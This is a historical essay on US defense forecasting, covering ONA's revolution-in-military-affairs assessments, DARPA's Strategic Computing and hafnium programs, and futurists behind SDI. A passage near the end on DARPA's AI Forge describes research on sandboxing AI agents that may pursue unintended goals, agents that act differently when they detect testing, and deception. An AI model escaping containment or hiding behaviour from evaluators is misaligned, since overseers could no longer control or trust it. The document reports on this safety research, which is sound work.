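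In July 1992, Marshall sent *The Military-Technical Revolution* (1992) to Cheney, then the Secretary of Defense. In his covering memorandum, he urged Cheney to read the four pages of questions and asked for a meeting. He also conceded that the highest priority for the next couple of years would be to shrink the armed forces "without demoralizing and destroying them", and that innovation could wait two or three years. Krepinevich later recalled being surprised that the reviews were generally favorable, because the assessment implied fundamental reform of the services. The reviews may have been favorable because the assessment did not yet require the services to give anything up.

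### Perry's steering group

Krepinevich finished a fuller assessment in July 1993. ONA then replaced "military-technical revolution" with another Soviet phrase, "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), because too many people thought the technology itself was the revolution.

Early in 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry set up a steering group, led by Marshall, to coordinate the Pentagon's work on the revolution in military affairs. At its first meeting Perry described a bet the Carter administration had made in the 1970s. That administration had maintained research and the size of the force but bought less equipment and let readiness decline, hoping that later budgets would pay for new weapons based on the research. The bet had paid off. The Clinton administration was maintaining readiness and research while cutting the force and limiting purchases, and Perry asked whether this was also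 a good bet.

In his *RMA Update* memorandum of 2 May, excerpted by Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Marshall at the Revolution* (2011), Marshall replied that he would, if necessary, cut the force further, and even the readiness of part of it, to free resources for longer-term goals. This was quite direct budget advice from an office that left the choice of programs to others. Official planning assumed two regional wars in the near term, against moderate-sized opponents with no nuclear weapons or special technical skill. Marshall complained that the Pentagon was paying little attention to the major competitors that might emerge in 20 to 30 years. He wanted it to use the next 10 to 20 years to experiment with new ways of fighting and new organizations.

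Marshall was more cautious about the forecast itself in the memorandum. In 1992 he had told Cheney there was a "strong consensus" that a revolution had begun. In 1994 he called this idea "a hypothesis or conjecture", though a plausible one. He may not have changed his mind, since he had also described the 1992 conclusions as tentative. But someone who read only the one-page summary in 1992 would have thought the forecast more certain than Marshall did.

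### What came true

Guided weapons made up fewer than one in ten of the bombs and missiles that American aircraft used in the 1991 Gulf War, and about two thirds of those used in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The contest between hiders and finders is easiest to see in Ukraine, where since 2022 both armies have used cheap drones to watch the front so closely that anything moving in the open is in danger.

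The list of sunset systems has been less consistently accurate. Drones have made tanks much harder to use in Ukraine, and in 2022 two shore-launched missiles sank the *Moskva*, the flagship of Russia's Black Sea Fleet. Companies and governments now launch large numbers of small satellites, as Krepinevich suggested they might have to. Yet the United States still builds giant aircraft carriers and crewed fighters, and armies still buy tanks. Krepinevich wrote only that such systems would "likely become progressively less central", so both admirers and skeptics of the forecast can find evidence for their view.

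He forecast the sources of new technology well. He expected it to appear increasingly in the commercial sector first, for instance, while the Army's STAR21 study, published the same year, missed several technologies that arrived that way. His forecasts about rivals were less accurate. Japan and Germany never entered the competition in earnest, and China, which he had put in the second group, became the main competitor. He also expected hierarchical societies to have trouble adapting, which fits badly with China's progress, although its forces haven't fought a major war with their new weapons. He thought that in ten years the regional power in Iraq's position would "almost certainly" be more formidable than Iraq had been in 1990 and would have mastered nuclear weapons. The next such war was against Iraq again, which was weaker than before and had no nuclear weapons. North Korea fits the description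 better, but it didn't test a nuclear device until 2006.

In 2002 Marshall wrote that the assessment had "held up well over time", and Krepinevich quoted him approvingly. Both men were judging their own work, and Kott and Perconti did not include the assessment in their later scoring.

### How much influence ONA had

Marshall got the idea from Soviet officers, who had got it from watching American engineers, so ONA can't take credit for the weapons. In 2010 Stephen Rosen, a political scientist, asked why Marshall saw a possible break in the way wars are fought when many other officials saw steady improvement. Rosen attributes this to Marshall's work on Soviet nuclear doctrine and to the intelligence he had seen on Soviet military thinking in the 1970s and 1980s. Rosen thinks the Gulf War mattered little to Marshall's own thinking and may even have inhibited new ideas in the American military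 more generally. Marshall, however, told Cheney in 1992 that the war had a "major role" in creating the consensus. Both accounts could be right, because a quick victory can persuade people that a revolution has started and also that they have already won it, which Krepinevich warned at the time would be a mistake. Rosen did not use ONA's internal papers and says that some of his judgments are speculative.

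Maddrell makes a stronger claim, that ONA significantly influenced defense policy. She took three subjects that ONA had studied (space, biotechnology and the biosciences) and found that the services were pursuing programs consistent with its work. But the services might have pursued them anyway, since biotechnology was advancing independently of ONA's studies. She has better evidence that ONA influenced the vocabulary of defense debates. By the late 1990s officers and members of Congress routinely talked about "transformation", and she traces the word's use in those debates to ONA's assessments of 1992 and 1993.

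Much less money followed. Maddrell reports that in 1997 the House National Security Committee authorized about $294 million for initiatives such as Army and Marine Corps field trials, and $10 million for a Concept Development Center under ONA, which the committee compared to the RAND of the early 1950s. The $294 million was roughly 0.1 percent of that year's defense budget of around $270 billion. In her account, the services relied on existing weapons and transformed "on the fringes".

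The best chance to change this came in 2001, when Rumsfeld became Secretary and alarmed the services by proposing that Marshall write the core of a strategic review. The top officers complained that they had been unable to contribute to the review or see it, and Rumsfeld replied that none of them had asked for a copy. Admiral Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, called ONA's view of the Chinese threat "overstated". In response to reports that Marshall wanted more B-2 stealth bombers at the expense of other aircraft, General John Jumper of the Air Force said that the service had "pretty much the right mix". In July a Pentagon spokesman denied to reporters that the strategy study they had been writing about had ever existed.

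The official defense review that followed did not seem to show Marshall's influence, though it did adopt a principle from ONA's studies, that the United States should build forces around useful capabilities rather than one expected enemy. Rumsfeld cancelled the Army's Crusader, a heavy self-propelled howitzer, in 2002, and Maddrell gives ONA some of the credit. The carriers and the F-22 fighter survived. Budgets rose steeply after the September 11 attacks, and the Pentagon could mostly avoid the kind of trade that Marshall had proposed in 1994. Krepinevich had more or less predicted this in 1992, when he wrote that civilian leaders rarely force innovation on the services because they don't stay long enough and have too much else to do. In the American cases he had studied, senior officers drove the change and protected the careers of younger officers who supported it.

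Iraq was a harder test of the revolution in military affairs. In spring 2003 American and allied forces took Baghdad in about three weeks, with far fewer troops than in 1991. In a paper dated 2 May 2003, the day after President Bush announced the end of major combat, Maddrell expected the lessons of Iraq and Afghanistan to help "decalcify attitudes in high places". But insurgents soon hid among civilians and attacked with roadside bombs, and American troops stayed until 2011.

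Krepinevich's assessment anticipated some of the difficulties of that war. It warned that enemies would hide, deceive and "hug" American forces to escape long-range weapons, included unconventional warfare among the ten missions it discussed, and noted that troops might still have to take and hold ground. But its central picture was of an attack on an enemy's "jugular" that would succeed without first defeating most of the enemy's forces. The invasion came fairly close to that but did not settle the war. ONA deserves only limited blame, because other people planned the occupation. Still, its job was to ask how rivals would respond, and it had helped popularize an idea of war that dealt much more with destroying targets than with governing a country afterward.

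### Threats and friends

ONA's critics complained instead that it exaggerated threats. In 1999, The Nation traced this pattern back to the 1970s, when Marshall reported that the CIA was seriously underestimating Soviet military power and the Secretary used the report to get more money from Congress. In 1991, ONA warned that North Korea could wipe out Seoul within ten days. In the mid-1990s, it concluded that China would soon be able to defeat the United States in a regional war. The magazine replied that most Chinese soldiers had weapons that were 25 years old and that China's air force had no long-range bombers.

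The Nation was probably right about China in 1999, and ONA was right about where China was heading. In 2025, CNAS published a defense of the office that called its early warnings about China prescient. They were, although "soon" was wrong. The same defense would be less convincing for the Soviet Union, which collapsed while Marshall was still urging high military spending. Someone who warns about every rival will eventually be right about one, so judging ONA's foresight would require knowing how often it decided that a threat was smaller than people thought. Most of its assessments are secret.

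The charge of favoritism is easier to document, at least as a conflict of interest. Krepinevich went on to run CSBA. ONA sponsored a CSBA study of the military uses of space in 2001, and in 2002 CSBA published the 1992 assessment with praise for its influence. When Cohen proposed downgrading ONA in 1997, James Roche, a former Marshall aide who had become an executive at the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, helped lead the campaign that stopped him. According to Maddrell, Cohen later placed the office under the National Defense University and reduced its influence with a revised directive in 2000. Loyal former staff kept ONA alive, spread its ideas, and wrote much of its history.

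### Robots, biology and AI

Public sources show only part of ONA's interest in more speculative technology. In 1992 Krepinevich named biotechnology, robotics and directed energy as fields that might overtake the information revolution before it was complete. He thought revolutions might begin to overlap, so that armed forces would have to start on a new one before they had absorbed the last. Ten years later Marshall wrote that the next wave of change would come from "the biological and human sciences".

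Andrew Marshall, director of the Office of Net Assessment (ONA), commissioned work on biotechnology, including a January 2002 study. ONA's summer study that year covered the biosciences, with particular attention to decision-making, hierarchy and communication between people. Maddrell mentions genetic engineering to produce a "super soldier" as one of the more controversial ideas in the studies she reviewed. American analysts also continued to read what rivals believed, and found Chinese officers writing about nanotechnology weapons.

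There is much less public evidence of work on AI under Marshall. The 1992 assessment treated automation as a way to save time in finding and attacking targets, a much narrower idea than machines that match human intelligence. These papers focused on who would exploit a technology first and what a rival might do with it. ONA's method suited such questions well because a net assessment compares competitors. It is less clear how the method would apply to a technology that might harm both sides regardless of who was ahead.

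### Closure and partial return

James Baker, a retired Air Force officer, took over from Marshall in May 2015. On 13 March 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office closed. In a memorandum that Breaking Defense obtained, he moved the civilian staff to "mission critical positions", sent the military staff back to their services and told officials to end all of ONA's contracts. The memorandum also gave the deputy secretary 30 days to plan how to rebuild the office in line with Hegseth's priorities. The Pentagon said publicly that the decision would focus resources on the most pressing security challenges.

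Senator Chuck Grassley had made a more specific complaint in February, when he wrote to Hegseth that he feared ONA was wasting money and not doing its job. He asked for information on the net assessments it had produced since 2007 and on ten years of its contracts. Grassley welcomed the closure and said that it would save more than $20 million a year (Lubin, 2025, *Pete Hegseth shutters Pentagon office that helped military leaders plan*). Politics also played a part. RSIS (2025), a school of international studies in Singapore, points to a Pentagon social media post of 14 March that accused ONA of taking part in the "Russian collusion hoax", President Trump's name for the inquiry into his 2016 campaign's links to Russia. These public reasons did not include any claim that ONA's forecasts had been wrong.

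When Hegseth closed the office, a Pentagon spokesman suggested that it would reopen with a new focus (*Hegseth closes Pentagon office focused on future wars*, Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2025). Hegseth restored it in October 2025 but lowered its rank. The Department of Defense list of senior posts names no director after Baker, which may mean only that whoever runs the office no longer counts as a principal adviser to the Secretary. That would be a considerable loss, because ONA never had much money and relied mostly on its direct access to the Secretary.

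## How DARPA turns forecasts into programs

Unlike the Office of Net Assessment, which could only warn that war was about to change, DARPA can pay to build things. To get DARPA's money, someone must turn a forecast into a project with a price, a deadline and a test, and that project may leave out much of the forecast.

### A pitch, a deadline and eight questions

A DARPA program manager is usually a scientist or engineer from a university or a company. According to *DARPA* (2017), a researcher's blog post, managers serve for three to five years and run programs that last two to five years and cost between $10 million and $400 million. In *DARPA* (2024), a transcript of questions from prospective contractors, the head of the agency's Information Innovation Office says that everyone who can make decisions has an expiration date on their badge. About a quarter of the office leaves each year.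 A manager who wants to see results must therefore choose something that can produce them soon.

People who want the job have to pitch an idea in a paragraph or two, explaining what they want to do, how people do it today, and what is new about their approach that might make it work. The office head gave the transporter from *Star Trek* as an example of an idea that would fail. Anyone can explain what it would do and how people travel now, but nobody has grounds for thinking it possible.

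These are the first three of eight questions that George Heilmeier, an engineer who directed DARPA from 1975 to 1977, wrote for judging research. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists the rest: who cares and what difference success would make, what the risks are, how much the work will cost, how long it will take, and what midterm and final "exams" will show whether it is succeeding. DARPA's *Structured for innovation* says that every program begins with answers to them. In The Learning Agency's *Does the Heilmeier Catechism Need a 2.0?*, former program manager Steven Buchsbaum described them more modestly, as a "useful conversation starter".

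DARPA is still open to bold ideas. It funds small preliminary projects, called seedlings, that are meant to move a concept from what DARPA calls "disbelief" to "mere doubt". In larger programs, a manager may fund several teams with rival approaches and learn which ones work, a practice that *The DARPA Model* calls a portfolio policy.

But a forecast that machines will match the human mind has no obvious final exam, so the manager has to find a part of it that can be tested, such as whether a vehicle can follow a certain road by a certain date. People then work on that narrower goal, although the larger forecast helps to justify the budget. Forecasts of danger fit the procedure even less well. One of Heilmeier's questions does ask about risks, but DARPA says the questionnaire is meant to decide "whether the risk is worth taking", which sounds mostly like the risk of wasting money. A manager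 could give excellent answers to all eight questions even if the proposed machine would become dangerous once it worked.

Heilmeier had trouble getting such answers about AI. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) recounts that in 1975 he had JASON, a group of academic scientists, look into DARPA's AI research. Saul Amarel, a computer scientist who was then a member, interviewed the field's leaders and wrote a two-page report, which said rather vaguely that AI was promising and would continue to achieve things.

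### The Strategic Computing Initiative

Eight years later DARPA made a much larger bet on the same field. Robert Kahn, who ran its Information Processing Techniques Office, thought that computer chips, computer design and AI software were ready for big advances, and that together they might produce machines able to see, hear, speak and think. He wanted to fund this "technology base" broadly and follow the research wherever it led. Robert Cooper, DARPA's director, had to win support from Congress, the White House and the armed services. He didn't believe they would back a technology base, so he insisted on military products with deadlines.

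The Japanese government's announcement of the Fifth Generation project, a national program to build intelligent computers, made Strategic Computing easier to sell to Congress. According to Roland and Shiman, many members found the Japanese project more alarming than the Soviet Union. President Reagan's defense buildup supplied the money. DARPA spent $1,000,417,775.68 on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, in addition to its ordinary computing budget.

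In the plan that went to Congress in October 1983, DARPA still imagined "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" that could carry out distant reconnaissance and attack missions, according to a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *DARPA Tried to Build Skynet in the 1980s*. But the plan also committed DARPA to three demonstration systems, one for each of the main services. The Army would get a self-driving vehicle, the Air Force an electronic assistant for fighter pilots, and the Navy a system to help commanders manage a battle.

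Practical politics affected even the choice of vehicle. Kahn had proposed an underwater vehicle, which would have been simple to steer and met few obstacles. But the Navy already had highly classified research on underwater navigation, so he reluctantly accepted a land vehicle, which would have to recognize roads, trees and ditches. Clint Kelly, who organized the demonstration systems, then asked vision researchers what milestones were reasonable. He thought their answers were too conservative and, as he recalled, "sort of added twenty percent". They objected, and he settled for somewhat less.

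Roland and Shiman's history is the main source for what happened next. DARPA commissioned it but withdrew its support before they had finished, and never gave them full access to its files. They got many of their best documents from the garages and attics of former employees.

### Three demonstration systems

The showpiece was the self-driving Autonomous Land Vehicle. In August 1984 the aerospace company Martin Marietta won a $10.6 million contract to build it. DARPA estimated that the vision system would need to run 10 to 100 billion instructions per second, while the computers of 1983 ran 30 to 40 million. The rest of the program was supposed to supply faster computers and better vision software. But DARPA signed many of the research contracts months after the vehicle contract, and some as late as 1986, so Martin Marietta's engineers had to start with off-the-shelf equipment.

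They also had less time than they expected. DARPA added a demonstration in May 1985, six months before the first planned one, perhaps to coincide with budget hearings in Congress. The vehicle, a white box on eight wheels, covered 1,016 meters of paved road in just under 18 minutes, which is slower than walking. The rules let it drive without its vision system for up to a quarter of the distance, and it used the system for 870 meters. DARPA claimed that this was a hundred times faster than any earlier autonomous vehicle.

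Then the engineers discovered how much a road can change. Shadows, patches in the asphalt, and dirt that trucks had tracked onto the pavement all caused the vehicle to make errors. In the fall, when the sun was lower, polished pebbles in the road surface glittered and interfered with the camera. One road-following program worked only on flat ground. Another could handle hills but not curves, and a third that could handle curves ran too slowly on the vehicle's computers.

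The next demonstration was always a few months away, so the contractors wrote software for that test. One company's program for avoiding obstacles worked only on roads, so the company couldn't try it out in a parking lot. After the first demonstration, Martin's engineers had concluded that "too much time was wasted doing things not appropriate to proof of concept". Roland and Shiman call this the "tyranny of the demonstration". Cooper had expected the demonstrations to pull research forward, but engineers avoided experimental software because they feared failing in public.

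The vehicle did get much better. In the summer of 1987 it drove across open country around gullies and bushes, on a route it had chosen from a digital map. That November it averaged 14 kilometers per hour on the road and steered around plastic trash cans. The next day a review panel visited, and one of the researchers, Takeo Kanade of Carnegie Mellon University, criticized the program as "too much demo-driven". DARPA dropped the remaining milestones and in April 1988 cancelled the vehicle. The Army had never shown much interest in it. One officer complained that it was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. (He had misunderstood the purpose, but nobody had given the Army much reason to understand it.)

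The National Academies' *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) credits the Autonomous Land Vehicle with the next major advance in outdoor robot driving. Carnegie Mellon continued the work with its own cheaper vehicles. One later reached 62 miles per hour on a highway using neural networks, a technique that Strategic Computing had discounted.

The Navy's battle management work was the most successful, largely because the Navy wanted it. At the Pacific Fleet's headquarters in Pearl Harbor, developers set up a test room near the operations center and supplied it with the same data the staff were using. Officers tried early versions and told the developers what to fix. One program, which tracked the readiness of ships and helped assign them to missions, did in ninety minutes what usually took the staff about fifteen hours. The Navy was using it routinely by 1987. A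 related system went to sea on the aircraft carrier *Carl Vinson*, where it was useful but could not keep up with events. The Carnegie Mellon researchers who built it had no security clearances, so they had to guess what information it would contain.

The Pilot's Associate was to combine five programs that would plan missions, watch for threats, monitor the aircraft, suggest tactics and communicate with the pilot. DARPA gave Lockheed's team $13.2 million and McDonnell's $8.8 million. The companies paid half the costs, hoping for an advantage in the competition to build the next fighter. The project ended with some useful components but no electronic copilot.

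### Why DARPA gave up on machine intelligence

Kahn's larger goal required tools that would work on almost any problem. DARPA paid two young companies, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop a general framework for expert systems that developers could load with the rules of any specialty. The companies never got one to work as planned, although programs written for a single job kept improving. Vision researchers had a similar experience. Much faster machines did not solve either problem, though many people in the field had hoped that AI mainly lacked computing power. Speech recognition was an exception, and by 1989 one system could recognize a thousand words from any speaker with 94 percent accuracy, close to real time.

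Staff turnover and budget cuts made matters worse. Almost all of Strategic Computing's founders had left by the end of 1985, as expected at an agency that hires staff for limited terms. Automatic budget cuts followed, and they fell more heavily on programs like Strategic Computing because Reagan had protected his missile defense program.

In 1987 Jack Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over the computing office. He thought AI was possible in principle but needed new ideas that money could not produce on demand. He compared pursuing it with a crash program to trying to row to the moon, which would not work however many rowers DARPA hired. The DARPA director's office backed him and, much as Heilmeier had a decade earlier, asked the AI managers what the field had accomplished and how to measure its progress. Schwartz cut spending on AI and robotics from $47 million in 1987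 to less than $31 million in 1989.

Schwartz favored parallel computers, which divide a calculation among many processors. These were improving steadily, and Stephen Squires, who ran that part of the program, could set a goal of a trillion operations per second. Nobody had a comparable numerical goal for machine intelligence. A 1989 plan for the program's second phase moved machine intelligence from its own level at the top to a place under "software", and DARPA gradually turned its attention to scientific problems that needed fast computers, such as weather prediction. Roland and Shiman write that only the accountants noticed when Strategic Computing formally ended on 30 June 1993. Congress never asked DARPA to explain what had happened to the work on machine intelligence.

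Schwartz's judgment was sound for the AI of 1987. Today's AI systems see, speak and reason well, but they are neural networks running on highly parallel chips. Strategic Computing did a lot for parallel computing and very little for neural networks, though Schwartz started a small program on them. The 1983 forecast now looks premature rather than foolish. An official deciding in 1988 whether to keep funding Strategic Computing could not have known that, and another decade of work on the same expert systems would probably not have helped.

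### The case for DART

Defenders of the spending on AI often point to DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool, which was never part of the original plan. DART helped the military work out how to move an army, including which ships and aircraft would carry what, in what order and by what route. Planners had done most of this by hand over days or weeks. Steve Cross, a DARPA program manager, compared them to "monks transcribing manuscripts by candlelight". DART cut the time to hours and let planners compare several plans.

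Developers built a working prototype of DART in eight weeks and delivered it to the military's transportation command as the 1991 Gulf War began, according to Wikipedia's *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool*. Roland and Shiman write that the military used it to help move the Army's VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. They also repeat the claim that DART's contribution to the war justified everything Strategic Computing had spent on AI.

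They report this only as something people say and give no calculation. Checking it would require knowing what the move would have cost without DART. The claim also covers only the money for AI, while much of the billion dollars went to chips and computers. It may still be true, since moving a corps is so expensive that small savings add up.

But DART would then vindicate the spending more than the forecast. DARPA started it after the program had largely given up on general machine intelligence, when a new office director, Barry Boehm, was choosing small projects with well-defined problems. Its success is a good argument for keeping skilled researchers on hand, because some of them will eventually be useful, but it does not show that Kahn's plan was working. AI researchers could be strict about what counted as AI. Allen Newell, one of the field's founders, told a colleague that a system he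 had helped design for an aircraft carrier contained no AI.

### The hafnium bomb

Strategic Computing promised things that nobody knew how to do. DARPA also funded work on a hafnium weapon after other scientists had looked for, and failed to find, the effect the weapon depended on.

A nuclear isomer is an atomic nucleus that holds extra energy for a long time before giving it off as gamma rays. The isomer hafnium-178m2 has a half-life of 31 years, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2005) cites estimates that a gram of it could release more energy than 200 kilograms of TNT. DARPA's budget documents put its energy at only 10,000 times that of TNT, gram for gram, which was too low by a factor of twenty or more. The hafnium normally releases this energy over decades, so a bomb would need a trigger to release it all at once.

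Carl Collins, a physicist at the University of Texas at Dallas, had been looking for such a trigger since the 1980s, when Reagan's missile defense program funded his work in the hope of building a gamma-ray laser that could destroy missiles. He continued after that funding ended. According to *Hafnium-178 isomer bomb* (2008), participants at a NATO workshop in 1995 agreed that hafnium was the best candidate. In 1998–99 Collins's group aimed a borrowed dental X-ray machine at a hafnium sample and reported that the X-rays had made it release energy faster.

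Claims about what the weapons could do grew quickly. Supporters talked about putting the power of a small atomic bomb into something the size of a hand grenade, and a Pentagon information center wrote that such weapons could "revolutionize all aspects of warfare". Existing nonproliferation treaties did not cover these weapons.

Peter Zimmerman, a physicist at the State Department, suspected that the idea was impossible but was wary of relying on instinct. In *The Strange Tale of the Hafnium Bomb*, published by the American Physical Society, he writes that he had no wish to become "the Stanford Hooper of hafnium", referring to the naval officer remembered for dismissing Enrico Fermi when Fermi came to explain uranium in 1939. So Zimmerman hired JASON to check the physics. According to *JASON and the Bureaucrats*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the review cost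 $20,000, and Zimmerman later wrote that it found "fatal flaws in the idea". Established nuclear theory also predicted an effect about a million times smaller than the one Collins had reported, according to Fourmilab, which dates the JASON review to 1999.

Scientists from three laboratories then tried to reproduce the result at Argonne National Laboratory, using an X-ray source far more intense than a dental X-ray machine's, but found nothing. According to Damn Interesting's *Half-Science and Hafnium Bombs*, Collins said their X-rays had the wrong energy. They repeated the experiment with the energy he specified and again found nothing, and he blamed other details. Park (2003), in *Hafnium-178 Bomb*, complained that some people in the Pentagon chose their scientific beliefs the way they chose a baseball team.

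DARPA funded the work anyway. According to Physics Today's *Conflicting Results on a Long-Lived Nuclear Isomer of Hafnium Have Wider Implications*, the agency planned to spend $30 million over fiscal years 2004 and 2005, then cut this roughly in half in the spring of 2004. William Herrmannsfeldt, a Stanford physicist on DARPA's hafnium panel, was sure the weapon could not work but worried that publicity about it might affect countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons.

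That June, the armed services committees of both houses of Congress recommended no funding for the Stimulated Isomer Energy Release (SIER) program, according to the American Institute of Physics's *Armed Services Committees Refuse to Authorize SIER Weapon Research* (2004). The administration had requested $4 million for fiscal 2005. Zimmerman estimated that ending the program saved at least tens of millions of dollars, more than JASON's whole budget for the year. POGO writes that Congress acted soon after the JASON review, but if the review dates from 1999, the gap was about five years.

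Collins's supporters have never conceded. His group later published more papers reporting the effect, and Wikipedia's *Hafnium controversy* repeats a claim that an independent test for DARPA confirmed it but that the result could not be published. A claimed but unpublished confirmation is weak evidence against the published failures, especially since theory also predicts failure.

### How the errors came to light

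Strategic Computing's failures became visible when people used its systems. A vehicle driving off the road was an obvious failure, and naval officers could tell within weeks whether a program saved them time. The demonstrations were therefore good at exposing overconfidence about vision, but much less good at testing the forecast behind the program, because passing every test would have shown only that a vehicle could follow roads. DARPA never had to announce that machine intelligence had failed. It moved to a goal on which it could report better numbers, and kept the computers and speech software it had funded under the old one.

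The hafnium program depended entirely on one effect, so there was little to salvage if the effect was not real. That also made the program easy to check. Outside physicists reached an answer with some calculations and time at an X-ray source, before DARPA spent most of the money. But they had no power over DARPA's budget, and Congress, which did, took years to act. JASON's standing with DARPA may not have helped. DARPA sponsored JASON in the Pentagon until the two fell out in 2002 over DARPA's wish to choose three new members, although nothing connects that quarrel to hafnium.

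Heilmeier's questions should have been enough. When asked why the approach would succeed, a supporter could point only to results that other laboratories had failed to reproduce, but when asked what difference success would make, he had a spectacular answer. Roland and Shiman suggest that perhaps 85 percent of DARPA's attempts fail, and an agency that expects most of its projects to fail can easily treat a refutation as ordinary doubt. Tolerating failure makes sense when nobody knows how to do something, as with AI in 1983, but much less sense when researchers have looked for an effect under the right conditions and haven't found it.

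Given the stakes, DARPA could reasonably have paid for one more careful test. But its program also set out to develop ways of producing the isomer before any independent group had publicly shown that the trigger worked, which is harder to defend.

### From AI Next to AI Forge

DARPA's leaders spoke about AI more cautiously after Strategic Computing. Arati Prabhakar, the director from 2012 to 2017, said that films and familiar products had given people an exaggerated idea of how fast AI was advancing. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A New Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, she described AI as powerful but still fundamentally limited, because even the best image-recognition systems sometimes made mistakes that no human would make. Defense Daily's *DARPA Developing Aircraft Brains That Can Think, Learn Mid-Mission* reports that she also called fears of rogue humanoid Terminators unfounded,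 since robots still coped poorly with the physical world. Her answer was fair for humanoid robots but did not address software that acts only on computers, where she thought AI was much more capable.

In 2018 her successor, Steven Walker, announced AI Next, a $2 billion campaign with a goal similar to Kahn's. Walker wanted to turn computers from specialized tools into "partners in problem-solving" with humanlike communication and reasoning, according to The News International's *US military investing $2 bn in next generation artificial intelligence*. The money covered about 20 projects, some of which already existed, so not all of it was new spending. The total was twice the cost of Strategic Computing, before inflation. This time much of the goal soon came within reach, but the chatbots that could discuss almost any subject a few years later came from companies that had spent heavily on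 making one kind of neural network larger.

By 2024 at least one senior DARPA official was asking openly about AGI. The head of the Information Innovation Office told contractors that the office was already good at applying AI to problems and most needed people who understood AI and its consequences for national security. The official asked how the United States would defend against AGI or "agents run amok", and whether the existential risk of AGI was "a thing or not a thing". DARPA's transcript shows that these questions came up in an answer about hiring, and the official offered no view on them. Prabhakar had earlier dismissed a version of this worry, but this office head wanted to recruit people to study it.

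Some managers have also adopted the vocabulary of AI forecasters. In slides for a conference talk, DARPA program manager Marge (2026) put "recursive self-improvement" beside two commercial models released in February 2026, from Anthropic and OpenAI. The phrase usually means AI that helps to build better AI, which then does the same, and many predictions of very rapid progress depend on it. But Marge also applied the phrase to a fairly modest example, a 1982 programming language that let programs examine and change their own workings.

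The hazard claim has since become a research program. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told DARPA to work with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests AI, on making AI systems easier to understand, control and defend. The result is *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA's guide for university researchers to fifteen problems the agencies want solved. DARPA drew the list partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defense and intelligence agencies.

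DARPA does not use the term AGI here, but it covers much of what people fear about AGI. One problem is to build a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what an AI agent can do, in case the agent has learned goals its operators did not intend. DARPA gives the example of an automated scientist that shows "rogue behavior". Another is to correct or pause an agent while it is working. A third is to test capable agents, which may notice that they are being tested and behave differently. DARPA therefore wants methods that look for deception and that estimate both average performance and the risk of rare catastrophes, which forecasting tournaments had never found a good way to score.

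This is Heilmeier's procedure applied to loss of control. "People may lose control of AI" is too broad to fund, but a researcher can build a sandbox and let an AI system try to escape. That work could reduce the danger and would also show how well current methods work. The procedure leaves out questions that this kind of experiment can't answer, such as whether the military should use systems that nobody can yet control, or how long to wait for the research.

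DARPA has already decided one such question, whether military systems should keep learning once they are in use. Such systems are harder to secure, because an enemy can feed them misleading data and slowly change their behavior. In *AI Forge*, DARPA takes the position that the operational benefits outweigh the risks and asks researchers to fix the security problems. In the same month it invited proposals for another program, *Decentralized Artificial Intelligence through Controlled Emergence (DICE)* (2026). The office in charge is again called the Information Processing Techniques Office, as it was when Kahn ran it.

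## Futurists, novelists and military conferences

Conference organizers usually ask a speaker for just a title and some slides, much less than DARPA asks of a program manager, so a forecast that would fail Heilmeier's questions can still reach an audience of officers. The armed forces have also run story contests and hired novelists to write scenarios. Most of these events achieve only the lowest level of uptake, in which people have heard the forecast. The boldest claim for outsiders' influence is that science fiction writers helped persuade Ronald Reagan to pursue a defense against nuclear missiles.

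### The Citizens' Advisory Council

These outsiders mostly offered their advice without being asked. According to The Space Review, the science fiction author Jerry Pournelle formed the Citizens' Advisory Council on National Space Policy after Reagan won the presidency in November 1980. It had about 50 members and the support of the L5 Society, which promoted space settlement. The guest list in L5 News' *Space, The Crucial Frontier* includes the novelists Larry Niven and Poul Anderson, a former astronaut, several aerospace executives, the weapons physicist Lowell Wood and John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence". One goal of the three-day weekend meeting was to produce an "insurance policy" for the space program, meaning a plan for the next fiscal year that the new administration would accept.

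The Council also pressed for missile defense. Pournelle knew Richard Allen, Reagan's first national security adviser, and through him the Council could get its papers to the White House. On 23 March 1983 Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) followed. Pournelle later said the speech had drawn on the Council's work.

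The dates rule out the strongest version of this story. In July 1979, more than a year before the Council existed, Reagan toured the underground headquarters of North American air defense in Colorado and learned that nobody could stop even one incoming missile. Martin Anderson, an adviser who went with him, proposed missile defense in a memorandum the next month. The physicist Edward Teller also made the case to Reagan in person in September 1982. Daniel Graham, a retired general, campaigned for a system called High Frontier, which Reagan did not adopt. The organizations of Lyndon LaRouche, a fringe presidential candidate, began promoting space-based defense in May 1982, and LaRouche claimed credit for SDI as well. Because so many people were lobbying for missile defense, Reagan's decision to pursue it is weak evidence that any particular one of them influenced him.

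In February 1983 the Joint Chiefs of Staff told Reagan that missile defense deserved more attention, and a few White House aides then secretly drafted the announcement. Wood worked closely with Teller, so the ideas he brought to the Council could also have reached the president through Teller. That August the Council met to draft a response to Reagan's speech, and Pournelle and the writer Dean Ing published the results as a book, which Reagan praised in a letter. The White House evidently valued these writers as allies. They probably helped somewhat to build support for SDI but had very little influence on the decision to start it.

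The speculative forecast behind SDI quickly received billions of dollars, mainly because President Reagan believed it. He insisted two years later that he wanted to end the need for nuclear weapons and that nobody should mistake the program for "just another method of protecting missile silos". Physicists had no agreed way to do this. In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that the candidate beam weapons would have to improve a hundredfold or more. The United States spent about $30 billion on SDI over roughly ten years and never deployed the shield.

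### Air Force 2025

In the summer of 1995 General Ronald Fogleman, the Air Force chief of staff, told Air University, which educates the service's officers, to spend a year imagining what the country would need to remain the dominant air and space power in 2025. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Shape of Things to Come* (1996), he wanted "maverick, out-of-the-box thinking", which a planning staff would sift afterward. Promising mid-career officers did much of the work, with help from scientists, historians and science fiction writers. They produced 3,300 pages in ten volumes.

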